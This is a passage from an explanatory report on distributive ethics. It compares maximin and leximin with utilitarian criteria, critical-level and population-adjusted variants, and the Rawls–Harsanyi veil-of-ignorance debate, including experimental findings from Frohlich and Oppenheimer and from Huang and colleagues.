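The total gives the opposite ranking, with 16 for S and 14 for T. Under leximin, T's one extra point in the second position outweighs S's three extra points at the top, and it would even if Ann had 9,000 in S instead of 9.

Leximin compares how well off people are at each position, regardless of who occupies it. Ben is the worst-off person in S, and Cal is the worst-off person in T. Moving from S to T lowers Cal from 5 to 2, but under leximin this doesn't count against T, because the worst-off person is at 2 in both.

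### Why maximin needs tie-breaks

Plain maximin ranks S and T equally, and ties like this could be common. Suppose one person has an incurable illness that will keep them at 2 whatever anyone does. Maximin then ranks (2, 5, 9), (2, 90, 90) and even (2, 2, 2) equally, so it doesn't help with decisions about the other two people. Because the sick person's level is the same in all three, leximin goes on to compare the next worst-off person.

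Amartya Sen proposed the tie-breaks in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). *Rawls versus Bentham* (Sen 1974) points out that plain maximin is also indifferent to transfers from richer to poorer people if somebody else is the worst off. The tie-breaks fix this.

Following Sen, John Rawls described a tie-breaking version of his principle, but he doubted that anyone would need it much. He thought that if a reform would greatly help people higher up, there would surely be some way to help those at the bottom too.

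### The difference principle

Economists often call maximin "Rawlsian" after Rawls's difference principle, but that principle applies to a society's basic institutions, such as its property law, markets and tax system, and does not rank societies by welfare. It permits social and economic inequalities only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. Rawls defended it by asking what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society.

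Rawls measured advantage by what he called primary goods, which are useful to people whatever they want from life. They include income, wealth, opportunities and the social conditions for self-respect. The least advantaged are a social group, such as unskilled workers, and the difference principle concerns what a typical member can expect over a lifetime.

Suppose a country can choose between three economic systems.

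| System | Unskilled workers' income | Skilled workers' income |
|---|---|---|
| Equal pay | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Moderate pay differences | **$30,000** | $60,000 |
| Large pay differences | $25,000 | $150,000 |

If income is the only primary good that differs, the difference principle selects moderate pay differences. Higher pay for skilled work raises production, and unskilled workers share in the gains. Large pay differences raise total income much further but cost each unskilled worker $5,000. Rawls gave equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity priority over the difference principle, so a system that violated either would be unjust no matter how much it paid unskilled workers.

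Measuring primary goods instead of welfare makes a large difference. In the earlier example, Ann and Ben share $180,000, and Ben, who has a chronic illness, gets half as much welfare as Ann from any given income. Total welfare is highest if Ann gets $144,000. Leximin applied to welfare favours giving the $144,000 to Ben, which puts both of them at a welfare level of 12. If Ann and Ben stood for two social groups and income were the only primary good, the difference principle would favour an even split, since any other division leaves one group with less.

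Rawls set serious illness aside when he worked out the principle and assumed that everyone's needs fell within a normal range. Sen proposes that a person who would be worse off than another at the same income should at least not get the smaller income. The even split and leximin pass this test, but the total fails it.

Leximin's ranking can also depend on whether it compares individuals or groups. If it compares individuals, one person in agony can determine which of two countries ranks higher. That person has almost no effect if it compares groups by what a typical member, such as a typical unskilled worker, can expect.

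Van Parijs (2021), in *Unjust inequalities*, also applies maximin to institutions, but he compares them by people's "real freedom", which requires both the right and the means to do what one might want to do. In his view, inequalities are unjust if other institutions could sustainably give more real freedom to the people who have the least. Someone could accept this view, or the difference principle, and still reject leximin as a way to rank societies by welfare.

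### Tiny gains at the bottom, large losses above

If two people's interests conflict and one of them is worse off in both options, leximin always favours that person, no matter how little they stand to gain. Economists call this condition Hammond equity, after Peter Hammond, who used it to derive leximin. *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (2025) notes that leximin favours a slight improvement for one person even if it requires large sacrifices by many well-off people.

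Arrhenius (2000), in *Future Generations*, describes a particularly bad case for maximin and leximin. Suppose a billion people have blissful lives at 100 and one person is in terrible pain at −100. In the alternative, everyone is in terrible pain at −99. Both rules rank the alternative higher, which Arrhenius calls a "dictatorship of the worst off".

Leximin gives no weight to the size of a gain or loss, even when only two people are affected. It ranks (−99, −99) above (−100, 100), although one person loses 199 points so that the other can gain one. A supporter of leximin might appeal to the separateness of persons and reply that nobody suffers the billion losses added together, but that reply doesn't help in this case, because only one person loses.

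Sen also thinks that when we judge a distribution, we normally care about both how well off people are and how much they gain or lose, and that Rawlsian and utilitarian rules each leave out one of the two.

Sen illustrates the problem with a pair of transfers. Suppose three people who get the same welfare from the same income have $10,000, $11,000 and $100,000. We take $1,000 from the poorest and $40,000 from the richest, and give it all to the person in the middle. The three now have $9,000, $52,000 and $60,000. Sen's "Joint Transfer Axiom" requires only that *some* pair of transfers like this count as an improvement. None does under leximin, because the poorest person loses. Leximin is harder to defend here than in a case where the poor lose out to the rich, because the person who gains $41,000 started out almost as poor as the person who loses $1,000.

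Rawls replied to objections of this kind that he had not designed the difference principle for abstract possibilities. He expected that in a real economy, changes that improve the prospects of the lowest group would usually also help the groups just above it, so a tiny gain at the bottom would not come with enormous losses for everyone else. If the economics is right, this is a reasonable defence of a principle for choosing economic institutions. It doesn't work for leximin as a general ranking, because a general ranking has to give sensible answers for every possible list of welfare levels.

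A better defence of leximin is that rejecting it leads to a conclusion many people would find hard to accept. Arrhenius thinks that giving enough people excellent lives instead of barely good ones must be able to outweigh a slight loss to one badly off person. But one could repeat that trade many times, making the same person slightly worse off each time, and then do the same to others. By transitivity, a society with some terrible lives and a vast number of excellent ones would be at least as good as a society of the same size where everyone's life is slightly good. Arrhenius, however, is not sure that this conclusion is counterintuitive at all.

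The belief that no amount of bliss could make up for a life of torment is a reason to favor something like leximin when the worst-off people have terrible lives. But it is a weak reason to rank (5.1, 5.2) above (5, 100), as leximin does.

### Sudden reversals

Leximin ranks (1, 100) above (1, 50), but it ranks (1.001, 50) above (1, 100). The 50-point difference decides the first ranking only because the worst-off people are tied, and in the second a gain of a thousandth of a point for the worst-off person outweighs it.

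Nobody can measure welfare to a thousandth of a point. Suppose we are comparing (1, 100) with a society where one person is at 50 and the other is at 1, give or take a hundredth. Under leximin, we cannot tell which society is better, even though we know that one person in the first is twice as well off as anyone in the second. Under the total, an error that small would matter only if the two totals were almost the same.

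Trying to fix this by treating small differences as ties, say those of less than one point, can make the ranking circular.

| Societies compared | Lowest levels | Next levels | Better society |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 30) and (5.6, 20) | Tie, since they differ by 0.6 | 30 and 20 | (5, 30) |
| (5.6, 20) and (6.2, 10) | Tie, since they differ by 0.6 | 20 and 10 | (5.6, 20) |
| (6.2, 10) and (5, 30) | 6.2 is higher by 1.2 | Not needed | (6.2, 10) |

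Each society is better than one of the others and worse than the other, so none of them is best. We could avoid this cycle by rounding every level down to a whole number before comparing, but this only moves the sudden reversals to the whole numbers. A rise from 1.999 to 2 for the worst-off person would then outweigh any loss to the people above them.

Plain maximin satisfies continuity, a condition Zuber uses to single it out when deriving it from limits on how much one group must sacrifice for another. But maximin is continuous only because it ignores the 50-point difference between (1, 100) and (1, 50) and ranks them equally. It also ranks (1.001, 50) above (1, 100), just as leximin does, so switching from leximin to maximin doesn't help anyone who objects to that ranking.

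### Is this a concern for equality?

Rawls described the difference principle as strongly egalitarian. In 1994, Dennis McKerlie questioned whether a concern for equality could lead to such a principle. He argued that if we care about equality, we should object to inequality between any two groups, so it is puzzling to judge inequality only by how it affects the worst-off.

In 2005, Bertil Tungodden and Peter Vallentyne proved that maximin follows from premises about efficiency and equality. One premise is strong Pareto. Another is that the more equal of two societies is better whenever strong Pareto can't rank them, even if we swap who has which level of well-being. They also assume transitivity, and that a perfectly equal society is more equal than any unequal one.

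The proof shows that (3, 6) is better than (2, 10), as maximin requires, by comparing each with a third society where both people are at 2.5. Everyone is better off in (3, 6) than in (2.5, 2.5), so (3, 6) is better by strong Pareto. Strong Pareto doesn't rank (2.5, 2.5) against (2, 10), because the first has the higher lowest level and the second has the higher top level. But (2.5, 2.5) is perfectly equal, so it is better than (2, 10). By transitivity, (3, 6) is better than (2, 10). The same argument works for any two societies whose lowest levels differ, using a third society where everyone is at some level between those two lowest levels.

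In *Is Maximin egalitarian?*, Barrett (2020) argues that the proof's premises contradict each other on any reasonable view of equality. Compare (19, 21, 21, 21) with (20, 20, 60, 100). Strong Pareto does not settle this case, and (19, 21, 21, 21) is much more equal, so the premise about equality implies that it is better. Yet the proof implies that (20, 20, 60, 100) is better, because its lowest level is higher. The only way to avoid the contradiction is to deny that (19, 21, 21, 21) is more equal. Barrett finds that the other known derivations of maximin either have the same problem or don't use a premise about equality at all.

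Barrett's objection succeeds against the claim that maximin balances equality and efficiency. It doesn't affect people who support maximin or leximin because they think a gain matters more the worse off the recipient is, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. They object to people being badly off, whether or not others are better off. Tarsney and Thomas describe one version of leximin as a limiting case of this view, with infinite priority for the worse-off. Supporters of leximin therefore have to explain why the priority should be infinite rather than just large, and the case of the billion people at −99 makes that very difficult.

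### Comparing the lowest levels directly

When population sizes differ, leximin needs an extra rule, because the shorter list runs out.

Bossert (1990), in *Maximin welfare orderings with variable population size*, extends maximin to populations of different sizes in the simplest way, by comparing only their lowest welfare levels. This avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, since no population at 0.1, however large, is better than a population at 100. But the rule ranks one person at 41 above any number of people at 40, as the average does. Unlike the average, it also ranks one person at 41 above a society with a billion people at 90 and one at 40.

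Under this rule, adding people can never make a society better. A newcomer above the lowest existing level makes no difference, and one below it makes things worse. For good lives, this comes close to the intuition that creating people is neutral. Unfortunately, the rule can also treat adding bad lives as neutral. If someone is at −60, adding a million people at −50 doesn't make the society any worse.

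Maximin also has a problem if we count everyone who has ever lived. The worst life so far is then part of every option we have, so all our options are equally good, except for any that would create an even worse life.

Zuber examines what such a rule implies for population size in a simple model where one generation shares a natural resource with the next. Suppose each person alive today could consume 10 units if nobody came after them, and whatever they leave behind doubles in value by the time the next generation uses it. If the next generation is the same size and everyone consumes the same amount, each person gets about 6.7 units. The worst-off people therefore consume the most if there is no next generation, so that outcome is best under the rule. In the same model, having a next generation can be better under the average if productivity grows fast enough, because the new people can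 then be rich enough to raise it.

### Filling the gaps with people at the critical level

*Leximin population ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1996) proposes critical-level leximin for comparing societies of different sizes. It sets a fixed level of well-being, the critical level, at which adding a person makes a society neither better nor worse. We can therefore add notional people at that level to the smaller society until it is as large as the other, and then apply ordinary leximin.

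Suppose one society has nine people at welfare level 90, and another has ten people at 11. If the critical level is 10, we make the societies the same size by adding a notional tenth person at 10 to the smaller one.

| Position | Nine people at 90, with a notional tenth | Ten people at 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 10 | **11** |
| Second to tenth | 90 | 11 |

A society of nine people at 90 is exactly as good as one with the same nine people plus a tenth at 10. That larger society is worse than ten people at 11, because its worst-off person is at 10. So the ten people at 11 are better than the nine at 90, even though the person at 10 doesn't exist in either of those two societies.

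This happens whenever everyone in both societies is above the critical level. The notional people take the bottom places in the smaller society's list, so the larger society always ranks higher, even if it has only one extra person and its members are far worse off. Critical-level leximin therefore implies Subramanian's Maximum Numbers Principle, and this result illustrates why the principle is doubtful.

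Under critical-level utilitarianism with the same critical level, people at 11 can also outweigh nine people at 90, but only if there are more than 720 of them. With a critical level of zero, leximin ranks ten people at 0.1 above nine at 90, while the total criterion requires more than 8,100 people at 0.1 to outweigh the nine. When the population is fixed, gains to better-off people can never outweigh a loss to the worst-off person under leximin, however many people gain, but when the population varies, an additional person can count for far more under leximin than under the total criterion.

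Tarsney and Thomas observe that adding one person slightly below the critical level makes a society worse, no matter how many people above it we add at the same time. With a critical level of 10, it would be bad to add one person at 9 and a billion people at 90, even though all of them would have lives worth living.

The rule has some advantages. It is separable, so nobody needs to know how the ancient Egyptians lived before deciding whether to have a child. Blackorby and colleagues derive it partly from the requirement that the welfare of the dead should not affect how we rank our options. It also avoids the Sadistic Conclusion if the critical level is zero or higher, because adding people with bad lives always puts a lower number at the bottom of the list than adding people with good ones. Critical-level utilitarianism ranks Huemer's 22 million people with slightly good lives below a million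 tormented people, but this rule ranks them above.

Blackorby and colleagues also consider positional-extension leximin, which allows the critical level to vary, but they find the version with a fixed level more ethically attractive.

### Weighting the lowest level by population size

Zuber rejects both approaches, since one gives population size no weight at all and the other lets a single extra person decide the matter. His alternative, population-adjusted maximin, multiplies the lowest welfare level by a weight that depends on the number of people. If n people exist and the lowest level is m, the society's score is

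κₙ × m if m is above zero, and

m if m is zero or below.

The weight for one person, κ₁, is 1, and the weights never fall as the population grows. One of Zuber's examples is

κₙ = (1 − θⁿ) / (1 − θ)

where θ is between 0 and 1. If θ is 0.9, the first person adds 1 to the weight, the second adds 0.9, the third adds 0.81, and so on. The weight gets closer and closer to 10 but never reaches it.

| Society | Lowest level | Weight | Score |
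|---|---|---|---|
| One person at 41 | 41 | 1 | 41 |
| 100 people at 40 | 40 | 10.00 | **400** |
| Nine people at 90 | 90 | 6.13 | **551** |
| Ten people at 11 | 11 | 6.51 | 72 |

The 100 people at 40 now rank above the one person at 41, and the nine people at 90 rank above the ten at 11. The Repugnant Conclusion does not follow either, because ten billion people at 100 score about 1,000, while a population at 0.1 cannot score more than 1, however large it is.

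Zuber proves that population-adjusted maximin avoids the Repugnant Conclusion only if the weights have a ceiling. A weight equal to the square root of the population, for instance, has no ceiling. With that weight, ten billion people at welfare level 100 score 10 million, and any population of more than ten quadrillion people at level 0.1 scores higher.

But a ceiling brings back Bossert's problem for larger populations. With θ at 0.9, 100 people at 41 score about 410 and eight billion people at 40 score about 400, so the smaller population ranks higher. A higher θ would only delay this until populations were larger, because weights with a ceiling must eventually almost stop rising, and from then on the number of people hardly matters. This is less extreme than preferring a single person to eight billion, and people who accept the average in such cases may not mind.

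Population-adjusted maximin always avoids the Sadistic Conclusion, but under it, adding a good life can still make a society worse. A society of one person with wellbeing 90 scores 90, and adding a second person with wellbeing 10 reduces the score to 19. Zuber defends this by arguing that adding a badly off person to a well-off population may increase inequality, so it need not be an improvement.

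Bad lives are a bigger problem for the formula, because it does not adjust for population size when the lowest level is negative. A million people at −10 score the same as one person at −10. Zuber concedes that this is probably not a good feature, and has developed leximin versions of the rule under which adding a bad life always makes things worse.

In Zuber's resource model, the rule with these weights can favour having a next generation. In his numerical examples, the best population size is usually very close to the size utilitarians would choose if they gave population size the same weight. When resources are plentiful, it is sometimes slightly larger, so concern for the worst-off does not have to mean fewer people.

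The complaint that only the lowest level counts still applies with these weights. With θ at 0.9, a world of eight billion people at 90 and one person at 10 scores about 100. A world of just two people at 60 scores 114, so it is better under this rule.

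## Choosing a society without knowing one's place in it

People tend to favour social arrangements that suit people like themselves. One way to remove this bias is to ask which society someone would choose if they did not know who in it they would be. Rawls called this imagined ignorance the veil of ignorance. The economist John Harsanyi had used the same idea in 1953, four years before Rawls first published on it. Both assumed the choosers would be rational and self-interested. Harsanyi concluded that they would choose the society with the highest average welfare, while Rawls concluded that they would choose the one in which the worst position is as good as possible.

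### One veil, two choices

Harsanyi's chooser assumes an equal chance of being each person, so in a society of n people each chance is 1/n. The chooser then picks the society with the highest expected utility. To calculate this, we multiply the utility of each position by the chance of occupying it and add up the results:

(1/n) × u₁ + (1/n) × u₂ + … + (1/n) × uₙ = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

Someone with an equal chance of being any member of a society would judge it by its average well-being. Rawls's choosers, whom he called the parties, have no probabilities to use, and they compare options by their worst possible outcomes. This makes maximin a rule for choosing under uncertainty. Rawls applied it to principles for institutions, but it can also rank the three four-person societies from the start of this report, X (5, 5, 5, 5), Y (4, 4, 4, 9) and Z (1, 1, 1, 15).

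Harsanyi's chooser picks Y, which has the highest expected level, 5.25, and Rawls's parties pick X, where nobody is below 5. Somebody who looked only at the best position would pick Z. The veil prevents favouritism, but we also need a rule for choosing under uncertainty before we can settle on a criterion.

### Equal chances

Rawls accepted that equal probabilities would be reasonable if the parties had to use probabilities, but he objected to using any without evidence for them. The probabilities matter here because Y has a higher expected level than X only if the chance of being the person at 9 is more than one in five.

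Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, replied that nobody can avoid using probabilities. Suppose you are offered one of two free bets, the first paying $100 if a certain candidate wins an election and the second paying $100 if the candidate loses. Refusing both would be foolish. If you take the first, you are treating the candidate's chance of winning as at least one half, and if you take the second, as at most one half. By the same reasoning, someone who follows maximin acts as if the worst outcome were certain or nearly so. If the best-off person in Y had 9,000 instead of 9, maximin would still select X whatever the chance of being that person, whereas an expected-utility maximiser would choose X only if that chance was below 1 in 8,996.

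Choosing one bet over another does not by itself reveal a belief about who will win, because someone with no idea still has to take one of the bets. For the betting argument to work, Harsanyi must also assume that all of a rational person's choices fit together as expected utility theory requires, which a supporter of maximin denies.

Harsanyi also defends equal chances on moral grounds, as a way to give everyone's interests the same weight. This is a better defence, because nobody is actually going to be assigned a random place in society and no evidence could bear on the odds. But it assumes much of what it is meant to prove. Someone who thinks the worst-off should have extra weight will not agree that equal chances, combined with expected utility, are the right way to represent equal concern.

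Rawls argued that a choice based on maximin would be easier to justify to other people, including one's descendants. Harsanyi thought it would be harder, since everyone except the worst-off could complain that their ancestor had given too much priority to somebody else. Three people in Y can complain that they would each have had one more point in X, while one person in X can complain that they would have had four more in Y, and deciding whose complaint is stronger raises the original disagreement again.

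### What the utilities measure

Harsanyi's rule can favour very unequal societies. If 999 people live at 1 and one lives at 100,000, the average is about 101, so the chooser prefers this society to one where all 1,000 people live at 100. This is the utility monster case again, except that the chooser has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being the monster. Hardly anyone would give up a good life for that chance.

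Harsanyi can reply that this reluctance shows the numbers are wrong. He measured utility as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had, through choices between gambles. If you are indifferent between getting one outcome for certain and an even chance of two others, the first outcome's utility is halfway between the utilities of the other two. So if you would refuse the gamble on the spectacular life, that life does not have a utility of 100,000 for you.

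The reply makes the result easier to accept, but the utilities may no longer match welfare levels. Suppose the numbers in X, Y and Z measure welfare, and a cautious chooser's utility is the natural logarithm of their welfare. The expected utilities are 1.61 for X, 1.59 for Y and 0.68 for Z. This person follows Harsanyi's rule and chooses X, as Rawls's parties do.

Rawls objected that such utilities express people's attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance. Harsanyi replied that the utilities measure how much things matter to people. If a man pays $5 for a 1-in-1,000 chance of $1,000, we can infer that $1,000 has at least 1,000 times as much utility for him as $5, perhaps because he badly needs a large sum. But he may have paid because he enjoys gambling or overestimates his chances.

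Harsanyi's chooser also has to compare the lives of people with different tastes. To judge a diet of fish for students in a dormitory, for example, the chooser must consider how much the students like fish. Harsanyi thought these comparisons were meaningful because the same psychological laws govern everyone. If I had your biology and life history, I would have your preferences, so comparing your welfare with mine means comparing two lives that I might have had. This explains why I would want what you want if I were in your place, but it may not show how to weigh a gain in your life against a gain in mine.

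### Harsanyi's case against maximin

Suppose you live in New York and can take a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying there, with a tiny chance that the plane will crash. Under maximin, you compare only the worst outcomes, which are a poor job if you stay and death if you go, so you must stay, however small the risk and however good the Chicago job. Harsanyi added that a person who followed maximin could never cross a street.

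Rawls recommended maximin only for unusual choices, in which probabilities are unknown or very unreliable, the chooser cares little about gains above a guaranteed minimum, and the other options could have unbearable outcomes. He argued that the choice behind the veil was like this. Harsanyi replied that maximin gives reasonable answers only when expected utility gives nearly the same ones. The choice between X and Y also fits Rawls's conditions poorly, because a life at 4 is only slightly worse than one at 5, and a life at 9 is much better.

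Harsanyi's other examples concern fairness. In one, a doctor has enough antibiotic to save only one of two patients with pneumonia. Patient A is otherwise healthy, while patient B has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Harsanyi thought the difference principle, Rawls's principle for institutions, would give the drug to B as the less fortunate patient. That does not follow if we apply leximin to whole lives. Suppose each patient's life so far has been worth 40, and the drug would raise the value of A's life to 80 or B's to 41.

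| | A's level | B's level | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat A | 80 | 40 | 40, **80** |
| Treat B | 40 | 41 | 40, 41 |

Whoever goes without the drug ends at 40, so the lowest levels tie, and leximin favours treating A. The objection holds only if B has had the worse life overall. If B's life so far had been worth 39, treating B would give (40, 40) and treating A would give (80, 39), so leximin would favour a one-point gain for B over a 40-point gain for A.

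Another example does not depend on this detail. A society can either teach advanced mathematics to someone with exceptional talent and a passion for it, or give a severely disabled person training that would bring them only minor satisfaction. Maximin favours training the disabled person, however much more the mathematics student would gain.

Rawls warned in *A Theory of Justice* that counterexamples may show only that a theory is wrong somewhere, while the aim is to find the theory closest to the truth overall. Harsanyi answered that these counterexamples count against the theory's central principle. Rawls also connected his principle with Kant's demand that we treat people as ends and not merely as means. Harsanyi objected that denying someone a scarce drug does not use that person for anything, and that if it did, giving absolute priority to B's small need would use A even more.

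In 1974 Rawls added that maximin "is a macro not a micro principle", meant for a society's basic institutions rather than for doctors or universities. Harsanyi called this defence "singularly inept" and asked how many people a case must involve before different moral principles apply. He is right that the problem remains when there are more patients, since a country must also decide whether to spend its health budget on the patients who would benefit most or on the sickest.

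Saving for later generations is a problem for both theories. If technology will make our descendants richer anyway, the difference principle seems to require no net saving, since saving takes from the poorer generation. Rawls avoided this by assuming that the parties care about their descendants. The philosopher Frank Ramsey calculated in 1928 that utilitarianism might require people to save more than half of national income. Harsanyi thought the true figure was much lower, partly because investments can lose their value, as many canals did when the railways came.

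Harsanyi expected the two theories to lead to similar choices in most situations. He recommended maximin as a useful approximation in the study of taxation, where it requires less detailed comparisons of people's utilities.

### Is a gamble the right model of fairness?

In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) distinguishes maximin as a standard of fair distribution from maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty, and sets out to defend the standard without relying on the rule. If this defence succeeds, Harsanyi's example of the Chicago job is irrelevant, but his examples about medicine and education remain relevant.

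Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that the disagreement was fundamentally about morality rather than decision theory. Rawls designed his hypothetical choice to represent people as autonomous and to make the result impartial and fair to each side, while Harsanyi designed his to represent an impersonal concern for everyone's welfare. On this view, whether the parties may use probabilities is a moral question that no discovery about rational choice could answer.

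Living in an unequal society also differs from losing a gamble, because the three people at 1 in Z never had the chance of being the person at 15 that a losing gambler had of winning. The veil gives them only an imaginary chance, and it is doubtful that this compensates them for anything. Harsanyi would reply that the chance only represents equal concern and is not meant as compensation. Still, the objection is close to the complaint about the separateness of persons, so anyone who found that complaint convincing against adding up welfare has the same reason to resist Harsanyi's lottery.

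### Would the chooser be certain to exist?

So far the same people exist in every option, so the total and the average rank the options the same way. When population size varies, the result depends on whether someone behind the veil could turn out not to exist. Two of the societies from the start can serve as an example: D has 100 people at 40, and B has 1,000 people at 6.

| What the chooser assumes | Expected level in D | Expected level in B |
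|---|---|---|
| "I will certainly be one of the people who exist" | **40** | 6 |
| "I am one of 1,000 possible people, and not existing counts as zero" | 4 | **6** |

Harsanyi's argument supports the average on the first assumption, that the chooser is certain to exist. It supports the total on the second, which gives the chooser only a 1-in-10 chance of existing in D. With N possible people, the expected level is then the total divided by N, and N is the same for every option. The maximin ranking also changes, from D above B on the first assumption to B above D on the second, because the worst position in D falls from 40 to 0 while the worst in B stays at 6.

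We can assume that the chooser is certain to exist or that they might not exist, but neither assumption is neutral between the total and the average. On the first, an extra good life counts for nothing in itself, which supporters of the total deny. On the second, we have to give never existing a value, and many philosophers think it has none. Parfit objected in *Reasons and Persons* that we can imagine a history in which we never existed, but cannot suppose that in the actual history of the world we might turn out never to exist. The veil therefore gives no independent reason to choose between the total and the average.

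### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 Harsanyi published another argument, which does not ask anyone to imagine being someone else. *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* (Sen, 1976) states its premises:

- Each person's preferences between risky options follow the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so that person ranks options by expected utility.
- Society's preferences between risky options follow the same axioms.
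- If every person is indifferent between two options, society is indifferent between them.

Harsanyi proved from these premises that social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. If it also makes no difference who has which utility, the weights are equal.

For example, Ann and Bob might choose between a certain utility of 5 each and a coin toss that gives one of them 10 and the other 0. Each expects 5 either way, so both are indifferent, and society must be too. Society also ranks options by expected utility and considers (10, 0) and (0, 10) equally good, so a toss between them is as good as either one. It follows that (5, 5) is no better than (10, 0), so the premises together rule out any concern for inequality in utility, although none of them is about inequality.

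The theorem covers a fixed population, so it supports the total and the average equally. Whether it supports either depends on what the utilities measure. Sen imagines someone who judges two societies, x and y, each with two members. The table shows how well off this person thinks the members are, and the utilities that represent the same person's choices between risky options.

| | First member | Second member | Sum |
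|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare in x | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Welfare in y | 0 | 10 | **10** |
| Utility in x | 4 | 7 | **11** |
| Utility in y | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The person follows the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and prefers x, which has the higher sum of utilities but the lower sum of welfare. The utilities already reflect a concern for the worse-off member, so Harsanyi's theorem is compatible with giving priority to the worse off, as long as welfare and utility are different. John Weymark later developed this objection.

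To derive utilitarianism, Harsanyi also needs the premise that von Neumann–Morgenstern utility measures how well someone's life goes. He believed this premise for the reasons he gave about the lottery ticket. Someone who doesn't share this belief can accept the theorem and still reject the total criterion.

### Fair chances and final outcomes

Peter Diamond objected to the premise about society's preferences in 1967. Suppose only one treatment is available, and Ann and Bob would benefit from it equally. Giving it to Ann and tossing a coin for it have the same expected total, so Harsanyi's rule ranks them equally. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Bob a fair chance. The table adds a policy under which chance gives Ann and Bob the same outcome.

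| Policy | If heads | If tails | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann gets the treatment | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 1, Bob 0 | 1 |
| A coin decides who gets it | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 1 | 1 |
| A coin decides whether both get it | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Ann 0, Bob 0 | 1 |

Peter Hammond pointed out a difficulty for Diamond. Once the coin has chosen Ann, she is certain to get the treatment, so fairness seems to require another toss, and another after that. Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal answered that a decision may depend on the past, and that Bob has already had his chance.

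In *Assessing risky social decisions*, Fleurbaey (2006) doubts that the coin toss improves anything. If a device already has the winner's name on it, an impartial judge does not care which name it is, so it should not matter whether the judge can read it. A coin is much like a device with an unreadable name, since the way someone throws it already settles how it will land. Fleurbaey suggests that we dislike giving the treatment straight to Ann because we suspect favouritism, perhaps through a family connection. If an earlier toss had selected her, the objection would disappear. This explains much of Diamond's intuition, but people who value fair procedures for their own sake will not agree that only the outcome matters.

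Fleurbaey instead judges each final outcome before accounting for risk. For each outcome, we find the level that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then take the expected value of those levels. If we judge outcomes by maximin, that level is the lowest level anyone has in that outcome. The first two policies then score 0 and the third scores 0.5. (5, 5) is now much better than a toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10), because it scores 5 and the toss scores 0.

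This means overriding what people want. Ann and Bob would both prefer the toss, which gives each an expected 5, to a certain 4 each, but Fleurbaey's maximin version ranks the certain 4 higher. He defends this by appealing to what an all-knowing judge would do. Such a judge would know that one of them was about to lose, and we know this too, though not which one. He argues that we should not base the decision on hopes that are bound to be false for one of them. When both share the same luck, we know no more than they do, so he respects their preferences.

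The argument also applies behind the veil, where somebody choosing between X, Y and Z knows everything about each final outcome except which person they will be. On Fleurbaey's view, an impartial judge does not need to know that. We can ask directly whether three lives at 4 and one at 9 are better than four lives at 5, without treating the choice as a gamble.

Intuitions about shared luck differ, though. Suppose the treatment saves lives, so that the third policy carries an even chance of no deaths or two deaths. Ralph Keeney observed that many people would rather accept one certain death than risk a larger disaster with the same expected number of deaths. They would rank the third policy below the first, while people who care about equal outcomes would rank it above.

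### What people choose behind a veil

*Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer 1992) reports experiments on this dispute with groups of five students in the United States, Canada and Poland. Each group discussed four principles for distributing income, and most groups had to choose one unanimously. In the basic experiments, the students then drew an income class at random and were paid real money in proportion to its income. One practice problem used four distributions of yearly household income, each with five classes. The averages below assume that the classes are the same size.

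| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest income | $32,000 | $28,000 | $31,000 | $21,000 |
| Lowest income | $12,000 | $13,000 | $14,000 | **$15,000** |
| Average income | **$21,600** | $20,000 | $21,200 | $18,200 |

Maximising the average income selects distribution 1, and maximising the lowest income selects distribution 4. Maximising the average with a minimum income of $14,000 selects distribution 3. Maximising the average with a gap of at most $15,000 between the highest and lowest incomes selects distribution 2.

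Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, about 78% chose the highest average income with a floor. Ten groups chose the highest average without a floor, and one chose to maximise the lowest income. The average floor was between $10,000 and $11,500 at the three North American universities and nearly $20,000 in Warsaw. In their discussions, students worried about people going hungry, but also wanted to reward work and keep the chance of a high income.

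This counts against the prediction that people would use maximin. It is weaker evidence against Harsanyi, because the experiment represented his view as maximising average *income*. Someone who wanted the highest average welfare would also want an income floor, since money does more good for the poor. Caution about risk could produce the same choice, but *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, 1987), the first report of these experiments, gives little support for that explanation. It found only one weak correlation between attitudes to risk and support for any principle. Participants more willing to take risks liked Rawls's principle slightly more.

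Psychologists have since used the veil to study moral dilemmas. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, asked some participants to imagine an equal chance of being each person in a dilemma and to say what they would want for themselves. These participants and a control group then judged the dilemma as it is usually posed. In one dilemma, pushing a man off a footbridge would stop a trolley from killing five others. Behind the veil, the chance of living is 5 in 6 if the man is pushed and 1 in 6 if he is not. Participants who had done the exercise were more likely than the control group to approve of pushing, and the same pattern appeared in cases about medicine, charity and self-driving cars.

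To test whether arithmetic alone caused the effect, the researchers ran a version with 735 participants about a self-driving car that could kill either its passenger or nine pedestrians. One group imagined a 1-in-10 chance of being the passenger, so they were equally likely to be any of the ten people. The control group imagined a 9-in-10 chance of being the passenger. The first group gave more support to saving the nine pedestrians.

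In a follow-up study, *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021) described two patients who needed a hospital's last ventilator, a 65-year-old who had arrived first and a 25-year-old who arrived moments later. Either would live to 80 if saved. Imagining an even chance of being either patient made participants more likely to favour saving the younger one, and reversed older participants' opposition to doing so. The effect appeared among 414 participants and again in a replication with 1,276.

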